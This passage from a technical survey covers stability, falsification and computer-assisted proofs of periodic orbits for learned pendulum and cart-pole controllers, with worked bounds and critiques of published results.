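The simplest repair is to subtract the controller's output at the target from its output at every state. For the pendulum formula, this means deleting the 0.27, which puts the equilibrium exactly at θ = 0 and changes the eigenvalues by less than 0.01. Markolf and Stursberg (2021) make the same repair in *Stability Analysis for State Feedback Control Systems Established as Neural Networks* by resetting one constant in the output layer. In one of their examples, the constant changed from 1.5865 to 1.5860, which corresponds to an equilibrium offset of only about 0.0004.

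Subtracting a constant changes the action in every state where the clip is inactive, so anyone who has tested the old controller has to test the new one too. The repair is also exact only for the model. The unwanted motor torque of 0.1 considered earlier would still move the rod's resting position by about 0.0065 radians.

Integral action can correct errors that the designer did not foresee. The controller adds up the error over time and increases its correction until the error disappears. Weber and colleagues added a form of integral action to a standard learning method and reduced the steady-state error by up to 52 percent. The running total is an extra state, so the linearisation has to include it. A badly chosen gain can also destabilise the loop. The drone in the 2021 flights had learned to use integral action in simulation, but the benefit did not carry over to real flight. Its engineers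 instead estimated the remaining error and shifted the reference by that amount, which fully compensated for the error.

### Building the equilibrium into the network

Some designers choose an architecture that puts the equilibrium at the target whatever the weights are. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (Wu, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023) suggests leaving out all constant terms when the required action at the target is zero. This works if the network's input is also zero there. In Gymnasium's pendulum task, the input contains cos θ, which is 1 when the rod is upright, so removing the constants does not guarantee zero torque in that position. With ReLUs, removing them also makes the kinks meet, as described above.

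Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues fix the slope as well as the value. They start from a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), the linear controller that minimizes a quadratic cost for the linearised plant, and add a smooth network N with its value and slope at the target removed. Without the terms that handle the action limits, one version is

u(x) = u_LQR(x) + N(x) − N(x*) − N'(x*)(x − x*)

where N' is the matrix of derivatives. At the target, the network's contribution and its first derivatives are zero, so the closed loop has the regulator's eigenvalues even if training went badly. On the 64-variable problem, these controllers stabilized all 100 simulated trajectories in the test, even after training on small data sets.

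This method requires a plant model accurate enough to compute the regulator, and training can no longer improve the controller's slope at the target. The guarantee is also only local, and Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues themselves call local stability a "bare minimum requirement".

Karg and Lucia repair a finished ReLU network instead. They change the last layer as little as possible so that the network matches the regulator in the piece around the equilibrium. In their two-variable example, the trajectories hardly changed, but only the repaired controller converged exactly. All the pieces share the last layer, so the repair also changes the controller far from the target.

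### Excluding a ball around the target

A full Lyapunov check tries to prove convergence from a whole region. Even if the equilibrium is in the right place, the check can be inconclusive near the target because the rate at which the Lyapunov function V falls shrinks to zero there. If V' = −‖x‖², then at a distance of 0.001 it is only −0.000001, and a verifier whose numerical bounds are looser than that cannot determine its sign. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026) explains that verifiers may therefore report possible counterexamples arbitrarily close to the equilibrium.

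A common response is to leave a small ball around the target out of the check. Wu and colleagues show that this still limits how long a trajectory can take to reach the ball. Suppose that outside a ball of radius ε, V is positive and falls by at least ζ at every step, and that trajectories cannot leave the region under study. A trajectory starting at V₀ then enters the ball within about V₀/ζ steps. With V₀ = 10 and ζ = 0.01, that is up to 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds for the pendulum, so the proof alone would not rule out a persistent solution in a 10-second episode.

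The trajectory may leave the ball again, because nobody has checked that V decreases inside it. Wu and colleagues bound how far it can go by assuming that the plant, the controller and V have bounded slopes, and that the controller's error at the target is at most proportional to ε. Once the state is outside the ball, V falls again and the state returns. This gives an ultimate bound, but often a loose one. For the pendulum formula without its constant, under explicit Euler, multiplying the slope bounds allows the state to jump to about 45ε in a single step, while the linearised closed loop reaches at most 2.9ε.

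The excluded ball can contain an offset, an unstable equilibrium or a small oscillation. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) states that with suitable extra conditions the method can give practical stability, meaning convergence to a neighbourhood, but that it does not establish asymptotic stability. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) improves on a box or ball by excluding a sublevel set of V. In continuous time, a trajectory that enters this set cannot leave if V falls everywhere on the boundary.

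Linearisation can cover the excluded ball around the target if the closed loop is smooth and the target is an exact equilibrium. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses it to certify the inner ball and uses a verifier for the rest. For the pendulum formula without its constant, the linearised equation gives a quadratic V that decreases throughout an ellipse reaching about 3.8 degrees in angle and 0.46 radians per second in speed. In continuous time, every trajectory that starts in this ellipse converges to upright. A ball of radius 0.06 fits inside the ellipse, so a verifier could exclude that ball and the combined proof would still establish asymptotic stability.

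## Searching for trajectories that never reach the target

The certified ellipse extends less than four degrees from upright, and more than 99 percent of Gymnasium's random starts are outside it. Proving convergence from a larger region takes a lot of work and is impossible if even one start in the region fails, so it makes sense to look for failures first.

### What counts as a failure

A persistent solution, as mentioned earlier, stays more than ε from the target x* for a whole episode. Cyranka and colleagues also define a persistent periodic orbit, which repeats exactly and stays more than ε away forever. For some n > 1, it satisfies

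x_{k+n} = x_k and ‖x_k − x*‖ > ε for every k ≥ 0

A persistent solution may still converge after the episode ends. In one pendulum simulation with a time step h of 0.0125 seconds, the rod stays away from upright for the whole episode of 1,000 steps, or 12.5 seconds, but settles near the top at 17.8 seconds. With an episode of 1,500 steps, the same trajectory would not count as a failure. A persistent periodic orbit never converges, so it would count as a failure however long the episode lasted.

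The choice of ε matters just as much. The one-degree offset of the Landajuela formula counts as a failure with ε = 0.01 and a success with ε = 0.02. The definitions also do not count an orbit as persistent if it passes within ε of the target once per turn and leaves again, even though it never settles.

The paper applies its definition loosely in its tables. Some of the pendulum trajectories listed as proven persistent solutions come within 0.01 of upright, in both angle and speed, after 5 to 10 seconds. These trajectories start slowly, and they would not meet the definition in a standard 10-second episode.

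### From a bad start to a candidate orbit

The search looks for starting states with the highest total penalty. For the pendulum, the penalty at each step is the reward with its sign reversed. The reward in the cart-pole task is cos θ, which ignores the cart, so Cyranka and colleagues add the speeds:

p = −cos θ + ½θ'² + ½v²

where v is the speed of the cart. They also switch off the rule that ends an episode when the cart leaves its track. The speed terms turned out to be necessary. With one symbolic formula, the pole settled about 0.01 radians from upright while the cart ran away faster and faster, and the original reward would have rated this as nearly perfect.

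The procedure has four steps:

1. For each integrator and time step, run CMA-ES several times. This evolutionary algorithm draws a batch of starts from a bell-shaped distribution, simulates an episode from each, and then shifts and stretches the distribution towards the starts with the highest penalties. It needs no derivatives, which suits a simulator that clips torques and speeds.
2. Rank the resulting starts by penalty.
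3. Take a stretch of each bad trajectory that almost closes on itself, and use Newton's method to look for an exact orbit nearby.
4. If Newton's method converges, try to prove that the orbit exists, as the next section explains. Also compute rigorous bounds on the original trajectory, so that rounding errors cannot have created it.

If g is one step of the simulator, an orbit of m states has to satisfy

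x₂ = g(x₁), …, x_m = g(x_{m−1}), x₁ = g(x_m) − (2πj, 0)

where j is the number of full turns the rod makes. For the 28-step rotation described earlier, that is 56 equations in 56 unknowns.

### The controllers in the comparison

For each task, Cyranka and colleagues trained a deep network with hidden layers of 400 and 300 neurons, using TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions. They then used states stored during training to build simpler imitations of that network. One was a small network with 10 neurons for the pendulum and 25 for the cart-pole. The others were symbolic formulas that an evolutionary search assembled from addition, multiplication and division.

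Imitation alone produced poor formulas. One pendulum formula had a mean return of only −1,061 before tuning. Adjusting the constants to raise the return, either with CMA-ES or by gradient descent, brought the formulas' performance much closer to the deep network's. The comparison also includes the formula of Landajuela and colleagues, which came from a different training method.

### What changing the simulator does to the return

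All the pendulum controllers in the table were built for the semi-implicit Euler method with a time step of 0.05 seconds. Cyranka and colleagues tested them over 100 episodes in each of four simulators, without retraining:

| Controller | Semi-implicit, 0.05 | Explicit, 0.05 | Semi-implicit, 0.025 | Explicit, 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 | −138 | −298 (−149) | −278 (−139) |
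| 10-neuron network | −157 | −304 | −311 (−156) | −290 (−145) |
| Landajuela formula | −150 | −703 | −318 (−159) | −994 (−497) |
| Formula tuned with CMA-ES | −165 | −659 | −331 (−166) | −1,020 (−510) |
| Formula tuned by gradient | −207 | −604 | −431 (−216) | −910 (−455) |

Returns at different time steps are not directly comparable, because every step has its own reward and halving h doubles the number of rewards in the same 10 seconds. The figures in brackets correct for this by halving the return. After the correction, the time step hardly matters under semi-implicit Euler, and the large losses all come from explicit Euler.

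The deep network's change from −149 to −138 is small enough to be sampling error. The Landajuela formula's drop to −703 is too large for that, and its standard deviation rises from 87 to 445. Both numbers fit a mixture of normal episodes and episodes in which the rod is caught in the rotation. A caught rod loses about 5.4 per step, or 1,080 per episode. If three in five episodes ended that way and the rest went normally, the mean would be about −708 and the standard deviation about 455.

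Explicit Euler has this effect because it adds energy to a swinging rod. With the motor off, a rod that passes the bottom at √60 radians per second should just come to rest at the top. In a simulation with h = 0.05, the rod instead crosses the top at about 2.5 radians per second with explicit Euler and about 0.6 with semi-implicit Euler. A controller trained with semi-implicit Euler has therefore never had to brake as hard as explicit Euler requires.

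For the Landajuela formula, the orbits at smaller time steps suggest that the rotation is not just an error introduced by explicit Euler. Under explicit Euler, the period of the rotation rises from 1.40 seconds at h = 0.05 to 1.84 seconds at h = 0.001. Under semi-implicit Euler, it falls from 2.02 seconds at h = 0.01 to 1.87 seconds at h = 0.001. The two periods are approaching the same value, so the exact equation of motion very probably has this orbit too. The training simulator did not show a fault that a real pendulum might well have.

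In these tests, Cyranka and colleagues let the controller act once per simulation step, so halving the time step also makes the controller react twice as often. Simulators for larger robots often set the physics step and the control interval separately. In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, a four-legged robot's controller acts every 10 milliseconds while the physics advances in steps of 2.5 milliseconds. A tester can then shorten the physics step without changing how often the controller acts.

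### The worst pendulum starts

The mean is a poor guide to the worst case, which matters most if an adversary can choose the starting state. Cyranka and colleagues ran their penalty search on episodes of 1,000 steps. In the training simulator, the worst return they found was −426 for the deep network, −927 for the 10-neuron network and −874 for the Landajuela formula. Under explicit Euler, the worst returns they found were −401, −747 and −5,391, respectively. They found no stable periodic orbit for the deep network on this task.

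For one of the tuned formulas, the worst return in the training simulator was −9,869.6. This equals −1,000π², the return for a rod that hangs motionless for all 1,000 steps. The formula's output is zero in that position, so the search had found the equilibrium that unavoidably remains near the bottom.

The deep network has such an equilibrium too, within 23.6 degrees of straight down. A rod that started exactly there would have a return of about −7,450 or worse over 1,000 steps, so the search's worst result of −426 is far from the true worst case. An unstable equilibrium is a single point in the space of starts, so an evolutionary search can easily miss it.

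A shorter formula, also tuned with CMA-ES, has a more troubling fault:

u = −(2.865 ω cos θ + 6.973 sin θ)/1.048

Cyranka and colleagues proved that from four starting states, the rod stays away from upright for 50 seconds in the training simulator. Each has a return of about −7,483, which corresponds to a rod roughly 2.7 radians from upright.

The equation of motion explains this. When the rod is 23.6 degrees from straight down, the formula's output is −2.66. The simulator clips this to −2, which balances gravity at that angle. Small movements leave the output beyond the limit, so the torque stays at −2. Without friction, the rod then rocks around the balance point without gaining or losing energy.

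In continuous time, this rocking lasts forever if its amplitude is below about 0.06 radians. The region where this happens and its mirror image together contain roughly one in 150 of Gymnasium's random starts, so a test of 100 episodes has about an even chance of missing both. The trajectory that took 17.8 seconds to settle comes from the same formula and starts almost exactly on the edge of this region.

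### Runaway carts

The cart-pole controllers were built for explicit Euler with h = 0.01. The deep network's mean return barely depends on the integrator: 383 under explicit Euler and 381 under semi-implicit. Switching to semi-implicit lowers the 25-neuron network's mean return from 333 to 273 and the symbolic formula's from 334 to 220. At half the time step, the deep network's means roughly double to 764 and 761, again only because the return counts twice as many steps.

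The worst cases are much less orderly. This table gives the lowest scores found over 2,000 steps, where the score is the penalty with its sign reversed:

| Controller | Explicit, 0.01 | Semi-implicit, 0.01 | Explicit, 0.005 | Semi-implicit, 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 227 | 307 | −1,182 | −396,075 |
| 25-neuron network | −521 | −2,684,697 | −2,344 | −798,442 |
| Symbolic formula | −29,878 | −41,447 | −8,694 | −11,204 |

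The deep network scored −396,075, an average loss of 198 per step, which requires speeds near 20 in the simulator's units. In 100 ordinary episodes with the same integrator and time step, its mean return was 761, with a standard deviation of only 18.

The very large numbers exist only because the search lets the cart keep going after it has left the track. In the normal task, the episode would have ended. Leaving the track is still a failure, but a score of −2 million is not fifty times as bad as a score of −40,000 in any practical sense. (The theorem about the symbolic formula in the paper's main text gives penalties ten times as large as the appendix does. The appendix agrees with the search results.)

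A runaway can also show up in ordinary test statistics. Under semi-implicit Euler, the 25-neuron network's penalty over 100 episodes had a mean of 1,413 and a standard deviation of 9,670. One runaway episode with a penalty of about 97,000 among 99 normal ones would produce both numbers. A standard deviation several times the mean is a good reason to look at the individual episodes.

### Size, stability and failed searches

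Cyranka and colleagues suggest that controllers with more parameters are more robust. Their mean returns fit this idea, but the evidence is weak. They tested only one deep network and one small network per task, and chose the deep network as the best checkpoint of its training run. The deep network learned from rewards and the small one by imitation, so differences in robustness could come from the training method rather than size. The worst cases also don't fit the idea, since under semi-implicit Euler with h = 0.005, the symbolic formula's worst score is far better than the deep network's. A proper test would train many controllers of each size in the same way and give each the same search budget.

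Their search can find unstable solutions, although they state that the solutions it finds are necessarily stable. For both of the tuned formulas in the pendulum table, the hanging equilibrium they found has eigenvalues with positive real parts, so it is unstable. They also describe the 17.8-second trajectory as following an unstable orbit before it converges. A search by simulation favours stable orbits, because trajectories drift away from unstable ones, but Newton's method converges to unstable orbits as readily as to stable ones.

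A long simulation does not establish whether the orbit is stable, because an unstable orbit can look stable until rounding errors grow. These errors start at around 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision, so if they double on each turn, they take about 50 turns to become visible. A 1,000-step simulation of the 28-step rotation covers only about 36 turns. The reliable check is to linearise the dynamics over one full turn around the orbit and compute the eigenvalues, as for an equilibrium.

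A search that finds no failing trajectory does not prove that none exists, as the deep network's missed equilibrium shows. If 100 random episodes all succeed, we can be 95 percent confident that failing starts make up less than about 3 percent of the distribution. A CMA-ES search that finds no failures gives no such bound, because its starts are not a random sample from that distribution.

The search may also miss worse starts just outside its boundaries. Many of the worst cart-pole starts found have a cart speed of 0.5, a pole speed of 0.5 and a pole angle 0.5 radians from straight down, and these values appear to be the edges of the search box.

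### Falsification with temporal logic

Engineers call a more general form of this search falsification. They write the requirement as a formula in signal temporal logic, which adds operators such as "eventually" and "always" to ordinary logic, and then look for a simulation that violates it. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) explain in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* that each formula also has a robustness score, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the requirement and negative if it violates it. "Always" takes the minimum of the score over time, and "eventually" takes the maximum.

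For the requirement "eventually within ε of the target", the score is

ρ = ε − min over t of ‖x(t) − x*‖

A negative score means that the trajectory is a persistent solution. To require that the state also remains near the target for a time S, one can nest the operators as "eventually, always for S":

ρ = max over t of min over s in [t, t + S] of (ε − ‖x(s) − x*‖)

This version also catches orbits that enter the tolerance ball and leave again.

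The robustness score and the penalty can rank trajectories very differently. If ε is 0.03 and the rod rests 0.05 radians from upright, its robustness is −0.02, a violation, but its penalty over a whole episode is only about 0.5. The penalty for a normal swing-up is hundreds of times larger, so a search for high penalties would never report the resting rod. Robustness is therefore better for finding any failure of the stated requirement, while the penalty is better for finding failures that accumulate a large penalty.

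An annual competition shows how much the result depends on the tolerance and the search method. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that controls the position of a levitating magnet. Whenever the position error exceeds 0.005 plus 3 percent of the reference position, it must fall below that bound within two seconds and stay there for one second. Each competing tool chooses how the reference position changes and has ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations.

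When tools could choose the shape of the input freely, random sampling found violations of the requirement in all ten runs, after 39 simulations on average. When the tolerance was raised from 3 to 4 percent, neither random sampling nor a tool based on Bayesian optimization found any violations in ten runs. ForeSee, which uses CMA-ES, found violations in nine of its ten runs, after an average of 326 simulations. Someone who had used only the first two methods could have concluded that the controller met the looser requirement.

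In an aircraft benchmark from the same competition, an F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system must keep the aircraft above the ground for 15 seconds. A method called Part-X found no crash in ten runs. Its 95 percent confidence interval for the share of starting states that lead to a crash was zero at both ends, to the printed precision. Other tools found a crash in every one of their ten runs.

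Language models are a recent addition to these tools. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-5-mini to generate each test input from the requirement and the results so far. It needed no more simulations than the best existing tools on 14 of 21 requirements. It did especially well on a car model, where signal names such as "throttle" and "speed" suggest what to try. On the magnet controller, it succeeded in only one run out of ten at the 3 percent tolerance and in none at 4 percent. It was limited to 100 simulations, but random sampling would usually have succeeded at 3 percent with that many.

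GLLMPro, a competition entry that used the larger gpt-5 and up to 1,500 simulations, violated both versions in all ten runs. Its input format was more restricted, so the comparison is not exact. Still, the earlier failures don't show a limit of language models in general.

### Larger robots

The pendulum has two state variables, the cart-pole has four, and the simulated four-legged robots in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* have 34. If the bad starts covered a tenth of the range of each variable, random sampling would hit them once in 100 tries on the pendulum, once in 10,000 on the cart-pole, and once in 10³⁴ on the robots. A search at that scale depends on the penalty increasing gradually as the start approaches the bad region.

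Recent work on walking robots mostly searches for harmful disturbances instead of harmful starting states. *Keep on Going* (2025) trains a second policy to disturb a humanoid robot's measurements and actions. A simple attacker spreads its disturbances evenly over time, so many occur when the robot is hard to destabilize. The improved attacker also learns which states are vulnerable and concentrates its disturbances there. Falls found this way are useful to know about, but they are not persistent solutions, because the robot might have kept walking if undisturbed.

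If a controller has memory, a search for trajectories that never reach the target has to vary the starting memory as well as the starting position. The memory is part of the closed loop's state, so the same robot position can lead to different outcomes depending on what the network has stored. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports stable limit cycles in the internal memory of trained recurrent networks, but none in the random networks used for comparison. The paper treats these cycles as a working part of the learned behaviour, so a cycle in the memory is not in itself a fault.

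## Proving that a bad periodic orbit exists

The search for bad starts produces lists of states that almost repeat. Such a list suggests a periodic orbit, but it can also appear where there is none. For example, the map x → 3.8284x(1 − x) has no orbit of period 3, because one appears only when the coefficient reaches 1 + √8, about 3.82843. A trajectory of this map can still cycle within about 0.01 of the same three values for nearly 200 steps, about as long as a pendulum episode.

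An exact repeat in a computer simulation does not prove that a periodic orbit exists. A computer can represent only finitely many numbers, so any deterministic simulation whose state stays bounded must eventually repeat a state, whether or not the underlying map has a periodic orbit there.

A computer-assisted proof starts with a trajectory that nearly repeats and uses it only as a guess. It then checks a few inequalities that together imply that a true periodic orbit exists close to the guess.

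### The contraction theorem

Moving everything to one side of the orbit equations from the search gives a function G of the whole list of states X = (x₁, …, x_m):

G(X) = (x₁ − g(x_m) + (2πj, 0), x₂ − g(x₁), …, x_m − g(x_{m−1}))

As before, g is one step of the simulator. G(X) is zero exactly when the list of states X is a periodic orbit. The single equation x = g(g(…g(x))) has fewer unknowns, but *On parameter loci of the Hénon family* (2015) explains that error bounds grow when the map is applied repeatedly, so the check is likely to fail. Solving G(X) = 0 for all the states together avoids this.

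The proof needs a candidate X̄ with G(X̄) ≈ 0 and a matrix A that approximates the inverse of the Jacobian DG(X̄), the matrix of G's partial derivatives. Cyranka and colleagues then look for three numbers that satisfy

‖A G(X̄)‖ ≤ Y
‖I − A DG(X̄)‖ ≤ Z₀
‖A (DG(X) − DG(X̄))‖ ≤ Z₂ whenever ‖X − X̄‖ ≤ r*

The norm of a vector is its largest entry in absolute value, and the norm of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values. Y estimates how far the candidate is from a true orbit, Z₀ measures the error in A, and Z₂ limits how much the Jacobian changes within a chosen radius r*. If

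Z₀ + Z₂ < 1 and Y/(1 − Z₀ − Z₂) ≤ r*

then G has exactly one zero within r* of X̄, and that zero is no farther away than Y/(1 − Z₀ − Z₂).

The proof uses the map T(X) = X − A G(X). Inside the ball of radius r* around X̄, the derivative of T has norm at most Z, where Z = Z₀ + Z₂, so T multiplies the distance between any two points there by at most Z. T moves X̄ by at most Y. A point within r ≤ r* of X̄ therefore lands within Y + Zr of X̄, which is at most r if r ≥ Y/(1 − Z). For such r, T maps the ball of radius r around X̄ into itself and contracts it, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem T has exactly one fixed point there. At that point A G(X) = 0, and since Z₀ < 1 makes A invertible, G(X) = 0.

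Hénot and Takayasu (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Proofs in Dynamical Systems*, compute the candidate X̄ and A in ordinary floating-point arithmetic and compute only the bounds rigorously. A poor X̄ or A makes the bounds too large for the check to succeed, but it cannot lead to a false theorem.

A failed check does not prove that no orbit exists. *Efficient method for detection of periodic orbits in chaotic maps and flows* (2007) describes a related test, the interval Newton method, that can also rule orbits out. For a given box of states, the test shows that the box contains exactly one orbit, shows that it contains none, or is inconclusive.

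### The bounds worked by hand

The map f(x) = 3.2x(1 − x) has an orbit of period 2 near 0.5130 and 0.7995. With X = (a, b), the function is

G(a, b) = (a − f(b), b − f(a))

Take the candidate (0.513, 0.7995). Since f(0.513) = 0.7994592 and f(0.7995) = 0.5129592, both entries of G are 0.0000408. The slope of f is 3.2 − 6.4x, which is −0.0832 at the first point and −1.9168 at the second. The Jacobian and a rounded inverse are

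DG = [1, 1.9168; 0.0832, 1]
A = [1.19, −2.28; −0.10, 1.19]

with a semicolon between rows. The bounds follow:

- A G(X̄) = (−0.0000445, 0.0000445) after rounding, so Y = 0.0000445.
- The rows of I − A DG(X̄) have absolute sums of about 0.0013 and 0.0027, so Z₀ = 0.0027.
- Moving a or b by at most r* changes each slope by at most 6.4r*. Multiplying by A gives Z₂ = 6.4 × (1.19 + 2.28) × r*, or about 0.0223 for r* = 0.001.

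Z₀ + Z₂ is then 0.025, and Y/(1 − 0.025) is less than 0.00005, far below r*. A true solution therefore exists within 0.00005 of the candidate. The fixed point 0.6875, used for both coordinates, also solves G = 0, so we must check that the solution's two coordinates are different. They differ by about 0.29, so the orbit has period 2.

*A Practical Guide to Rigorously Locate Periodic Orbits in Discrete Dynamics* (Alonso Mozo, Hénot and Lappicy, 2025) proves that the same orbit exists, using a slightly different version of the theorem and a much cruder candidate, (0.51, 0.79). The error bound is 1/64, and it drops to around 10⁻¹² with a more precise candidate.

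### Interval arithmetic and the wrapping effect

For a neural network, a computer has to calculate the bounds, and it rounds almost every result. Even 0.1 has no exact binary form. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with an interval that is certain to contain it. To add [a, b] and [c, d], the computer rounds a + c down and b + d up. For other operations, it also rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. If the upper end of the interval for Z₀ + Z₂ is below 1, the true value is also below 1.

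Interval arithmetic tends to produce wider intervals than necessary. If x is in [0.4, 0.6], then x(1 − x) is between 0.24 and 0.25, but interval arithmetic returns [0.16, 0.36] because it treats the two appearances of x as unrelated. Rychlik (2026), in *The Evolution of Computer-Assisted Proof in Analysis*, calls this the dependency problem.

Over repeated steps, the wrapping effect also makes the computed box grow. Suppose a map rotates the plane by 45 degrees at each step. The map stretches nothing, but the smallest upright box that contains a tilted square is √2 times as wide as the square. The program then rotates that entire larger box at the next step, so after 20 steps the box is 1,024 times its original width.

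The wrapping effect is the main obstacle to proving that a long trajectory stays away from the target. To prove this, Cyranka and colleagues run the simulator on intervals from start to finish. For one pendulum trajectory of 1,000 steps, they needed numbers with at least 163 bits of precision, compared with 53 in ordinary double precision. For the deep cart-pole network, they could not obtain rigorous penalties for the long trajectories. The wrapping effect is much less of a problem in the orbit proof, because G applies the simulator only once to each state in the list.

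The theorem also requires G to have continuous derivatives, which clipping and ReLUs can break. Cyranka and colleagues' code stops with an error if an interval contains a kink or a division by zero. They usually begin with r* = 10⁻⁴ and shrink it if the ball touches a kink or Z₂ is too large.

### The orbits proved for learned controllers

For the pendulum, their theorems cover three of the symbolic formulas in the earlier comparison, at these time steps in seconds:

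| Controller | Semi-implicit Euler | Explicit Euler |
|---|---|---|
| Landajuela formula | 0.01, 0.005, 0.0025, 0.001 | 0.05, 0.01, 0.005, 0.0025, 0.001 |
| Formula tuned by gradient | 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 | 0.025, 0.0125 |
| Formula tuned with CMA-ES | none | 0.05, 0.0125 |

The longest of these orbits has 1,870 states, so its proof handles 3,740 unknowns together. The most damaging entry is for the gradient-tuned formula under semi-implicit Euler with a time step of 0.05, because that is the simulator used to train it. The rod can rotate forever in that simulator, in orbits of 35 to 38 steps. One cannot detect these orbits from the formula's mean return there, which is −207.

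Cyranka and colleagues report that the orbits incur a penalty of at least 0.18 in reward at every step. They calculate this from the formula's raw output, but the simulator penalizes only the clipped torque, so the minimum penalty is somewhat smaller.

They also proved the small cart-pole oscillations mentioned earlier, under a deep network with hidden layers of 400 and 300 units, and they know of no earlier proof of this kind for a deep controller. The 0.036 by which these orbits miss the target is a lower bound on

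max(|v|, |θ|, |θ'|)

where v is the cart's speed. This is a seminorm, which means it can be zero for states other than the target. It ignores the cart's position, so a cart standing still with its pole upright counts as a success anywhere on the track.

The motion is mild. Under explicit Euler, one cycle lasts 74 steps, or about 0.73 seconds, and the pole never leans more than 0.0614 radians, about 3.5 degrees. The task's reward is cos θ, so this orbit loses less than 0.002 per step, or less than 1 over a 500-step episode. The pendulum rotation under explicit Euler loses about 5.4 per step. Both orbits are persistent for a small enough ε, so persistence alone does not measure harm. An engineer also needs to know how large the motion is and what it does to the machine.

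Cyranka and colleagues could not complete the cart-pole proof at a time step of exactly h = 0.01, so they made the time step an extra unknown and added one equation to compensate. They proved that the orbit exists in a simulator with h = 0.009808, about 2 percent shorter than the original step. This is strong evidence that the original simulator has a similar oscillation, but it does not prove that the oscillation repeats exactly.

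### Multipliers and stability

The contraction in the theorem belongs to T, a tool for solving equations, and has no bearing on whether the closed loop itself draws trajectories towards the orbit. That depends on the orbit's multipliers, the eigenvalues of the product

Dg(x_m) ⋯ Dg(x₂) Dg(x₁)

which describes what one full round does to a small displacement. As for an equilibrium in discrete time, moduli all below 1 mean asymptotic stability, and any modulus above 1 means instability. For the period-2 example, the product of the slopes is (−0.0832) × (−1.9168), or about 0.16, so a small error shrinks roughly sixfold per round. Putting the error bounds into the slopes keeps the true value between 0.158 and 0.161, which makes the stability a theorem too.

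The existence theorem works equally well for unstable orbits. Alonso Mozo and colleagues used it on maps of the form μx(1 − x) to prove the existence of 8,906 unstable orbits and 372 stable ones.

Cyranka and colleagues claim that their orbits are necessarily stable but report no multipliers to support this. Their 28-step rotation for the Landajuela formula, under explicit Euler with h = 0.05, is simple enough to test.

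It starts at θ = 3.94871 with ω = 8. Following it through the update rule shows that the simulator clips the torque at all 28 steps, so a small displacement does not change the action anywhere on the orbit. The simulator also clips the speed to 8 at four of the steps. This erases any small difference in speed and makes one multiplier exactly zero. To find the other, start with a displacement of δθ = 1 and δω = 0, in arbitrarily small units, and apply

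δθ_{k+1} = δθ_k + 0.05 δω_k
δω_{k+1} = δω_k + 0.75 cos θ_k δθ_k

with δω reset to zero whenever the simulator clips the speed. After 28 steps, δθ is about 8.8. The orbit is unstable, and the statement in the paper is wrong for this case.

Rounding errors would take about 16 turns to make this instability visible, and an ordinary episode has time for only seven.

This instability doesn't bring the rod to the top. In Cyranka and colleagues' simulations, many trajectories entered the rotation and stayed in it. The rotation as a whole can attract trajectories even if those near one exact sequence of 28 states move away from it. At full speed the rod moves 0.4 radians between updates, so a small shift in timing changes the angle at which it drops below the speed limit, which in turn changes its energy as it passes over the top.

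In continuous time this effect disappears. Every trajectory that reaches the speed limit leaves it at the same angle, about 0.41 radians past the bottom, where gravity begins to outweigh the motor. After that, all these trajectories follow the same path. The orbits proved to exist at h = 0.001 also reach the limit, so if the rotation persists in continuous time, the loop is asymptotically stable under the simulator's rules. A real rod has no speed limit, so its stability would need a separate check.

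A rigorous stability proof is possible even for a large network. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) studied a language model that receives its own averaged prediction of the next token as its next input. This forms a closed loop with a state of 896 numbers, though the loop is not a controller. Using interval arithmetic, Jones proved that the loop has an orbit of period 8 and that this orbit attracts nearby states. The orbit's largest multiplier is about 0.011.

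### Orbits that belong to the simulator

All the controller proofs above concern the simulator's map g. A time-stepping rule can lose orbits of the equation of motion and create spurious ones.

A simulation with a fixed time step can miss a periodic orbit, as the oscillator x'' = −x shows. Its exact solutions trace circles in the plane of position and velocity with period 2π. Cyranka and colleagues describe it by a radius and an angle, for which Euler's method keeps the radius fixed and advances the angle by h per step. With h = 0.05, a full turn would take 125.66… steps, and because π is irrational, no whole number of steps completes a whole number of turns. The simulated points gradually fill the circle without repeating. A proof with a fixed time step can therefore fail even though the true motion is periodic, so an adjustable h helps.

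The result also depends on the coordinates. If we apply explicit Euler to position and velocity instead, each step multiplies the radius by √(1 + h²). At h = 0.05 the radius grows by about 17 percent per turn, so the periodic orbit no longer exists.

Rychlik gives an example of the opposite error:

x₁' = −2x₁ − x₁²/(1 + x₂⁴)
x₂' = −30x₂ − x₂²/(1 + x₁⁴)

From any start with positive coordinates, both variables decay to zero. Near the origin, an exact step of h = 0.1 multiplies x₂ by e⁻³, about 0.05. Heun's method, which takes a trial Euler step and then averages the slopes at its two ends, multiplies x₂ by 1 − 3 + 3²/2 = 2.5, so the simulated state moves away from the origin even though the origin is a stable equilibrium.

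On the x₂ axis, Heun's method reduces to

g(x) = 2.5x − 0.1x² − 0.02x³ − 0.0005x⁴

The curved terms stop the growth, and the state settles into a cycle through about 4.614, 7.215, 3.965 and 6.970. The slopes of g at these points multiply to 0.46. In the x₁ direction, each step multiplies a small displacement by 0.82, or by 0.45 over four steps. Both four-step multipliers are below 1, so the false orbit attracts nearby states. Rychlik also cites a theorem by David Singer, which implies that almost every starting point on the axis between 0 and 8.31 converges to this orbit.

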